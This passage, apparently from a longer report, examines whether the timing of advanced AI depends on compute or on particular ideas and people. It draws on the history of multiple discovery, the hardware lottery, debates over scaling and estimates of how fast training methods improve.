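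In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) compared the order in which inventions appeared in different parts of the world. He used an archaeologist's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that people had made independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. The order was nearly the same in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. When he added the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53, the correlation was 0.85. Some of this order was unavoidable, since people had to make blades before they could make axes. But Kelly also found patterns with no obvious cause, such as pottery always coming before metalwork.

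Societies can develop technologies in the same order but at very different times. The Aztecs were still not smelting iron in 1519, more than 2,500 years after people in the Near East had begun to. These comparisons are therefore much stronger evidence that the form of technology is fixed than that its date is.

More recent separations are more comparable to modern research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews cases where politics cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help. He learned that Soviet researchers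 had done a lot of work on such problems.

Clancy adds that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, or had exchanged them. Still, once similar people with similar tools stopped reading each other's work, their research diverged within a few years. When AI laboratories that read each other's papers build similar systems, some of the similarity probably comes from copying.

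### From Ogburn and Thomas to Kelly

Many people have arrived at the theory of multiple discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, names Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of multiple discovery in "Are Inventions Inevitable?". They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

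The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought many discoveries look single only because other scientists dropped their work when they heard the news. Barnett and colleagues quote him on this point.

Merton was more cautious about inevitability in his 1963 paper. He thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians usually don't know how many people tried and failed to make a discovery, so nobody knows how many capable people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders paid for only one or a few projects on each problem, to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for a while. He also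 didn't think scientists were interchangeable. He argued that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of scientists to do so.

Kelly thinks the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its particular form is not. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and voltages. Some kind of electric light was bound to come, but it didn't have to be a coil of tungsten in an oval bulb. Whether an invention was inevitable therefore depends on how broadly one describes it. Machines that learn from data were much more likely to be invented than the specific case of a transformer that predicts text.

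His best example concerns nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived a formula for calculating the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. Secrecy kept the teams from sharing their work, so this is unusually clear evidence of independent discovery. But only two teams used the formula in their experiments, and only one of those made a bomb. If any one team had been missing, the others would still have found the formula, but its absence might have changed who had the bomb.

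Even Kelly allows that Einstein may have been about ten years ahead of everyone else with relativity. He takes this from the biographer Walter Isaacson, who wrote that somebody else would have found it, but "not for at least ten years or more".

### Counting the discoveries nobody made

A list of multiples contains no discoveries that everybody missed. A simple model in *Little Science, Big Science*, a 1963 book by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, shows why this matters. In the model, 1,000 blindfolded people, representing scientists, each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, representing discoveries. Some people reach for the same apple, which leaves other apples that nobody reaches for.

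The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting independent chance events:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

P(k) is the share of discoveries with exactly k finders, and m is the average number of finders per discovery. With m = 1, the shares are:

| Number of finders | Share of all possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
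| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

In this model, about 26% of possible discoveries are multiples, meaning that more than one person finds them. A historian sees only the 63% that somebody found, and 42% of those are multiples. The historian could cite many multiples and conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though scientists missed more than a third of what they could have found. Possible discoveries would need an average of about 4.5 finders each for only one in twenty of the discoveries made to depend on a single person. But the model doesn't include time, so a missed discovery may only be delayed.

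The psychologist Dean Simonton compared the model with historical records. According to Kelly, Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases, counted how many had two finders, three finders and so on, and found that the numbers followed a Poisson curve. Kelly takes this to mean that who discovers what is essentially random. But the lists include only multiples, so we have to extrapolate from the curve to estimate how many discoveries had one finder or none. If the curve is right and its average is near one, it also implies a great many possible discoveries that nobody made.

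The number of people who independently make each discovery may not follow a Poisson distribution. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 of Simonton's. In all four, discoveries with many finders were more common than this distribution predicts. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Under a Poisson distribution with an average of one finder, only about one discovery in 12,000 would have seven or more.

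The likely reason is that some problems attract many researchers and others attract almost none, which means more discoveries are missed. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have 1.8 finders on average and the other half have 0.2. The overall average is still one, and the share with more than one finder barely changes, from 26% to 28%. But the share that nobody finds rises from 37% to 49%. Scientists miss 17% of the popular half and 82% of the unpopular half.

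Li and colleagues still think their results support Merton's main claim, that discoveries come from their historical context more than from isolated genius. But their dataset is weak evidence for that. It groups papers that each replaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and such papers may not have made the same discovery or made it independently. For example, they describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix of DNA independently in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick did, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements.

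### How often there is a second inventor

A better approach is to start with a set of discoveries chosen for some other reason and count how many were made independently more than once. Clancy collected several estimates of this kind. In a 1966 survey of academic scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of protein structures, a field where researchers deposit their results before publication, found that 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. Official disputes over who invented first suggest a rate of only about 0.02% for American patents.

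If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in the next 20 years is between 54% and 67%, so most papers report discoveries that nobody else would make in that time. Important discoveries are more likely to be made by someone else because more people look for them. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure for an important discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years falls to 12%.

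*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) found much higher rates among famous inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline. For 105 (55%), more than one person had described a workable idea, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock worked out from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He says he can't have judged every case correctly.

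These are probably the best figures to compare with the landmark ideas in AI. They are high enough to rule out a history that depends on a few lone geniuses. But 38% is slightly below the 42% in Price's model, in which people miss more than a third of possible discoveries.

Ideas are most at risk of being missed when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that several people invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental mistakes. Potter thinks the danger may be small, because his list includes inventions that people valued only later, and the rate of multiple invention is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not count those inventions separately from the rest.

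Rediscovery can also be slow compared with the growth of compute. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, there is an even chance that rediscovery takes more than six and a half years. Under the growth rates used earlier, extra compute and other software progress take 11 months to make up for a missing tenfold improvement. So as long as growth stays fast, the compute view depends little on the rediscovery of ideas that save a fixed amount of compute, but it does depend on the rediscovery of ideas that no amount of compute can replace.

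### Backpropagation and image networks

Nearly every modern neural network learns by backpropagation. The procedure starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each adjustable number would affect that error. Several people found it:

- Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in his master's thesis in Finland in 1970, without applying it to neural networks.
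- Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks.
- David Parker and Yann LeCun had each worked out versions by 1985.
- David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it popular in 1986.

They seem to have worked largely unaware of one another, although Linnainmaa was solving a different problem, so his work is less clearly the same discovery. By the 1980s, enough people had come up with the idea that removing any one of them would probably have delayed it by a year or two at most. But the 1986 paper came 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and 12 years after Werbos's.

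Slow computers do not explain the wait. One network in the 1986 paper, which learned the relationships in two family trees, had roughly 600 connections and took about half a billion arithmetic operations to train. At Moravec's million instructions a second, training would have taken a few hours at most, even if each operation required several instructions. A likelier explanation is that few researchers were working on neural networks, especially after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging book about them in 1969.

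Merton pointed out that a discovery can go unnoticed, and that making it several times improves the chance that somebody hears of it. People who argue for inevitability tend to leave this out. Backpropagation is an example, since it had so many discoverers partly because the early ones failed to attract attention. Someone who holds the compute view can reply that the delay did not matter much, because backpropagation became really valuable only with large networks, which needed the computers of the 2010s.

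The earliest of those large networks are better evidence for the view. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, trained a convolutional network, now known as DanNet, on graphics chips and won several image recognition contests. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the much larger ImageNet contest with a similar network, AlexNet. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

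The two efforts were about a year apart. They were not fully independent, since the AlexNet paper cites the Swiss group's work, but Krizhevsky wrote his own code for graphics chips, and both groups built on LeCun's convolutional networks of the late 1980s. Without AlexNet, another group would probably have won the contest with a convolutional network within a year or two. Nvidia had made its graphics chips much easier to program for general purposes in 2007, so people found this use for the hardware soon after it became practical.

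### How often AI gets a new paradigm

Some researchers think that language models will never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm, or basic approach. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that this would not put AGI far off, because new paradigms have come every few years. His landmarks include neural networks (1950s), an early layered network called the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024).

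To estimate the next wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, if nothing has happened for *a* years, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is *a* / (*a* + *t*). He wrote nine years after the transformer, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

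The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander considers Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI systems can increasingly help them.

Alexander's list gives only limited support for "every few years". It has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, and the short gaps all come after that. More researchers may have sped up progress, but recent steps may also look larger now than they will later. Alexander counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a landmark here, but in his review of Cotra's forecast he judged the same change too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had expected.

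Astral Codex Ten also makes a better argument, which does not rely on the dates. Frontier laboratories have little reason to risk a new approach while the current one keeps improving with scale. If it stopped improving, they would try the proposals they already have. They could also scale up a successful one quickly, whereas scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. This would work if the missing idea already exists and somebody recognises it, as eventually happened with backpropagation. Laboratories now have far more people and compute for testing neglected ideas than anyone had in the 1970s, so they would probably need much less than 16 years, though they cannot test an idea that nobody has had.

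## The case that particular ideas, machines and people matter

Laboratories can test a neglected idea quickly only if it runs well on the chips they own. Those chips suit some ideas far better than others, and the AI researcher Sara Hooker thinks this often decides which ideas succeed. Other defenders of the contingency view argue that a few people and events have most of the influence on history, or that new ideas matter more when extra compute brings smaller gains.

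### The hardware lottery

The title of Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, but most of the field took up deep networks only in the 2010s. Hooker blames much of this delay on the general-purpose processor, or CPU. Training a network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves a huge number of small, similar calculations. A CPU does only a few of these at once and fetches the data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips do thousands at once, because drawing a video game means repeating much the same calculation for every point on the screen. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network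 that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job on a few machines with graphics chips.

Some engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited programs based on logical rules. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI students had to learn, also suited such programs. There was no consumer market to fund the development of chips for neural networks, and ordinary CPUs improved so fast that a special chip soon lost its advantage.

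Sutton treats computation as one thing that keeps getting cheaper. Hooker argues that which kind of computation gets cheaper depends on who is buying chips, and that the chips suited to neural networks happened to get cheaper because people bought them to play video games.

Someone who holds the compute view can answer that hardware still drives progress. Neural networks succeeded once computation became cheap enough, as that view predicts. The arrival of graphics chips was also only partly luck. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, so chipmakers had to build hardware that did more calculations in parallel anyway.

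If computation halves in price every 18 months, the delay formula implies that a tenfold advantage from graphics chips saved roughly five years. That is much longer than the 11 months calculated earlier for a tenfold gain, because spending on AI was not yet growing quickly. Five years is an upper limit, since somebody might have built a suitable chip for another purpose. Still, without video games, something like AlexNet could plausibly have come several years later.

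The lottery may affect what form AI takes more than when it arrives. Hooker's example from 2019 is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. That example looks weaker, because Google and the start-up Inception both showed fast text diffusion models on existing chips in 2025.

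Researchers can also influence what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which also helps to create a market for them. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years, which is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI company. The harder problem is that a chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so designers prefer to build for methods that are already popular. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, also makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, which leaves little spare capacity for unusual designs.

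Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but researchers can look for likely losers of the hardware lottery. A model built on such an idea would learn more from each arithmetic operation than a transformer does, but perform fewer operations per second on today's chips. If models like this overtook the transformer once somebody built chips for them, that would show that existing hardware has been shaping the form of AI. Ideas that fit today's chips badly are just worse if their models also learn no more per operation. Capsule networks never matched the best ordinary networks on large image collections, so they are not a convincing case so far.

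### Are the returns to scale weakening?

In 2020, Hooker doubted that making networks bigger would keep producing worthwhile gains. One image network had nearly twice as many parameters as its predecessor, but its accuracy was only 80%, compared with 78.8% for the earlier one. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* goes further and argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly.

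Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to Dubach, Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

But the number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 7×10²³ FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 4×10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama-3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. BLOOM's developers used so little text that training it took only about half as much compute as training Llama-3 8B. Some of the trend Hooker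 describes comes from developers learning to use compute for more data instead of bigger models, and the rest comes from software progress, so the trend doesn't mean that extra compute has stopped helping.

The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most fields people would call this a failure to scale. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually bring developers with small budgets close to the leaders. Under the scaling law fitted to small transformers, a tenfold compute advantage lowers the loss by 0.54 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the curve held to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same advantage would lower it by only 0.08.

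A small difference in loss can still matter a lot. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell only slowly between 2022 and early 2026, while the models went from writing short pieces of code to doing tasks that take people hours. Post-training accounts for some of that improvement, but the example shows that models can keep getting more useful as their loss curve flattens.

Events in 2026 went against the idea that scaling is dying. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) warns that scaling is harder in practice than people assume, but still describes it as the foundation of the AI industry. The loss on OpenAI's code also began to fall much faster. A scaling law predicts that yearly improvement will shrink if methods stay fixed and compute grows steadily, so either compute grew much faster than before or the methods and data got better. If better methods were the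 main cause, Hooker was right that methods matter but wrong that the overall approach was running out.

Hooker argues more convincingly that scaling laws predict a model's loss but not what it can do. Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts* quotes her objection that abilities that "appear out of nowhere" are by definition ones the laws failed to predict. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) similarly argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim that error falls with compute can be proved wrong, but the claim that new abilities will emerge cannot, unless somebody specifies which abilities and when.

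A direct test would keep the methods and the mix of data fixed, train models with 10 and then 100 times more compute, and score them on useful tasks. If each tenfold increase improved the scores clearly less than the one before, that would be evidence for Hooker's view. Large laboratories could run this test, but they have little reason to spend so much on an outdated method.

Hooker has founded Adaption Labs, which Fortune (2026) calls a significant bet against the industry's belief in scale. The company aims to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining. Its investor Mozilla Ventures says that techniques of this general kind can improve performance 5 to 20 times with a fraction of the compute. Even if that meant a 20-fold compute-equivalent gain, it would equal only about 14 months of progress at the growth rates used earlier. To change the date by much more, the company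 would have to find an advance that more compute couldn't provide.

### Unequal influence

Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Ilija Lichkovski replies that rough similarity is not enough, because he thinks influence follows a power law, a distribution in which a few cases account for most of the total. Two histories could then be alike in most respects and still differ because of a few events.

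Lichkovski's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. Lichkovski argues that history contains many moments like these, so differences build up over time instead of cancelling out. He adds that the same invention can have different effects in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much harder to use with thousands of characters than with an alphabet.

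Petrov may have changed the date of advanced AI, since a nuclear war in 1983 could have set computing back by decades, but his case isn't evidence that particular researchers are hard to replace. Proponents of the compute view answer that a person can have enormous influence even if someone else would soon have done the same work. For example, AlexNet changed the field, but a Swiss group had trained a similar network a year earlier.

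A mathematical answer is that the delay from losing an improvement grows only with the logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain, so delays are less unequal than gains. Suppose the gains follow a power law starting at 1, which means no gain, and the top fifth of improvements provide 80% of the total gain and the top hundredth 53%. If each improvement were removed on its own and the delays added up, the top fifth would account for 52% of the total delay and the top hundredth for less than 6%. At the growth rates used earlier, only one improvement in a hundred would cause a delay of more than 19 months.

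Some advances can therefore bring much larger gains than others without their absence causing much longer delays, as long as more compute can make up for what is missing. More compute can't make up for a war, a collapse in investment or the lack of an idea that has no substitute. Lichkovski's argument is strongest in these cases.

To test whether a few people steer technology, historians could rank discoveries by importance and estimate how far behind the next person was on each. The answer would be yes if the most important discoveries had the longest gaps. The evidence in the previous section mostly points the other way, because important problems attract more researchers. Relativity, where the gap may have been ten years, is an exception.

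Some people accept most of the determinist argument and still think choices matter. Keller, who identifies as a technodeterminist in *Water Above the Ocean*, compares AI to the end of British rule overseas. The colonies were all going to become independent, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people. On this comparison, choices would still affect how AI turns out even if its arrival date were fixed.

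### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist during its bet on scale, so his doubts about scaling carried unusual weight. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

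Scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But good training text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He said there were now more companies than ideas because everyone had copied the same recipe.

Sutskever's deeper objection was that models generalise much worse than people, meaning they cope less well with situations unlike their training. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out" before reaching this kind of learning, which he thought was 5 to 20 years away.

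Sutskever distinguished poor generalisation from inefficiency. Training on long tasks is inefficient, for example, because a model usually learns nothing until somebody grades the result. A value function, which estimates along the way how well the task is going, would let it learn sooner. But Sutskever thought developers could do anything without a value function that they could do with one, only more slowly. Poor generalisation might be a problem that no amount of compute can fix, in which case the date of advanced AI would depend on when somebody thought of a solution.

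Sutskever also argued that finding such ideas takes relatively little compute. His team trained AlexNet on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and he made two other points that also support the compute view. He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to convince anyone, and that companies would probably converge on the same technical approach eventually.

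Another reply to that view is that research itself depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Both this length and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But the link between compute and algorithms is an assumption of the model, and two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other.

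Sutskever's claim has had a mixed record so far. OpenAI's loss fell rapidly during 2026, which makes it hard to say that pretraining had run its course by 2025, though better ideas may have caused some of that fall. His own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), then made a large purchase of compute. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply it with new chips that would increase its compute about tenfold. Bloomberg put the deal at $5 billion, according to Verdict. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits his view that ideas come first and large computers second, but it also means his idea, whatever it is, needs a large computer to compete.

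Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can judge its idea yet. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, and gave it a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year.

The most informative result would be an SSI model that learns new skills far more efficiently than its rivals' models, even when the rivals have much more compute. If they matched it within a few months without copying SSI's method, the idea was probably close to discovery anyway. If they still hadn't matched it after years of trying with far more compute, Sutskever would have shown that one idea can determine when an advance happens.

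## How fast training methods and data improve

How much a new idea could matter depends partly on how much ideas have contributed so far. Researchers measure that contribution, called software progress, in two ways. Some train old and new models and compare the compute each one needs to reach the same result. Others fit a trend to results that developers have already published. The first method gives cleaner comparisons, but it is expensive, so researchers have mostly used it with small models.

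### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much less compute later image networks needed to do as well as AlexNet. Cotra based her software forecast mainly on this paper. The measurement had three steps:

1. They trained a copy of AlexNet and noted its accuracy. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images.
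2. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each one first reached that accuracy.
3. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet reached that accuracy in 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over that period.

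The figure of 44 is approximate. Their AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those passes would have cut the gain to 30. The training schedule also mattered. Shrinking the training steps smoothly, instead of in sudden drops, often raised a later network's measured efficiency by two to four times but hardly changed its final accuracy.

The answer can also depend on the target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better methods then seem to explain nearly everything. Hernandez and Brown checked one harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found that the compute needed halved every 17 months, almost the same rate. Machine translation improved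 much faster, with a 61-fold gain in three years.

They thought 44 was probably too low because their method counts only improvements made after a capability exists. For example, they guessed that matching AlphaGo at Go by simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. The contingency view depends heavily on ideas that make a capability practical for the first time, which the AlexNet comparison leaves out.

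### Fitting a trend to language models

Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate how fast language models had improved. They went through these steps:

1. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. For about 231 of these, they had everything they needed, namely the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). The models dated from 2012 to 2023.
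2. They started from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where α and β set how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow.
3. They added a time trend by replacing N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt), where t is the number of years since a starting date. This means that each year's methods make every parameter and every token count for a fixed percentage more than the year before.
4. They tried about 90 versions of the formula. To test each version, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss.
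5. They calculated the doubling time. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 6.1 months, and the median across versions was 7.5 months. An earlier draft gave 8.4 months for the preferred version, and people usually quote the rounded figure of eight.

If effective compute doubles every 7.5 months, it grows about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. This much-quoted number is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, across versions of their analysis, ran from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Over nine years, the slow end gives a 28-fold gain and the fast end gives more than 10¹⁹-fold, though they say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast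 rates.

They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. On a logarithmic scale, that is 58% of the growth in effective compute, close to the 54% implied by the growth rates Crox used to correct Cotra's forecast.

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which take the improvement in predicted performance from adding each factor and average it over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, bigger models and datasets produced 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods produced 5–40%. The share from methods fell over time, from about 44% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They think the most likely reason is that spending on compute rose sharply after 2018, since they found no sign that methods had started improving more slowly.

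### When some laboratories have better methods

The time trend assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would make a university group's methods in 2025 as good as Anthropic's. Laboratories also decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

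If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gains from their methods look like gains from data, and software progress seems slower than it was. But a company with much better methods may be able to release the leading model without much data, and have no reason to collect more. If that is the usual pattern, extra data looks less useful than it is, and software progress seems faster than it was.

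Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

He also gives a rough argument that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that keep methods fixed put β, the exponent for data, at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The growth rate b equals the effect of time on loss divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes software progress look nine times faster than it is. If the whole estimate were off by that much, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Anson Ho, a lead author on the original study,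 called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold figure is probably much too large, though, because most of the gap has a simpler explanation. The experiments used a formula with the floor E, and Ho and colleagues' preferred version has no floor. Suppose a shortage of data accounts for a tenth of a model's loss. An exponent of 0.37 on that tenth then looks like an exponent of about 0.037 on the whole loss. Better use of data also reduces only that tenth, so leaving out the floor shrinks the apparent effect of time in the same proportion, and b stays about the same. Ho and colleagues did find that adding a floor made little difference to their doubling times.

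Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. His general objection still holds, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. He recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute.

### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates of how fast training methods and data improve for Epoch AI. Including error bars, the estimates ranged from improvement by a factor of about 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the science for governments, gives a range of only 2 to 6, based on a single 2024 study.

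Some of the highest estimates come from picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitting a line to show how fast the compute falls over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It reports that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold when its author weighted the capability levels by judgement. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

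These lines often rest on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

The lines also measure catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached. Distillation makes catching up much easier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. But distillation doesn't advance the frontier, so catch-up rates probably overstate how much sooner software progress makes new capabilities arrive.

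*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale of capability. With training compute held fixed, capability rose by about 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168 units. A year of software progress therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Across three families of models, estimates of this multiplier ranged from 1 to 50.

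Ho's own best guess was a 10-fold improvement per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training, which most estimates barely capture because developers publish little about the compute it uses. He suggested that his answer could change from day to day.

Ho was also suspicious of the estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho suggests that better data explains much of the gain, and that a few design changes may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

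*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, is more sceptical. It estimates that the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 is probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer itself, the correction to model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues made in 2022, and better data.

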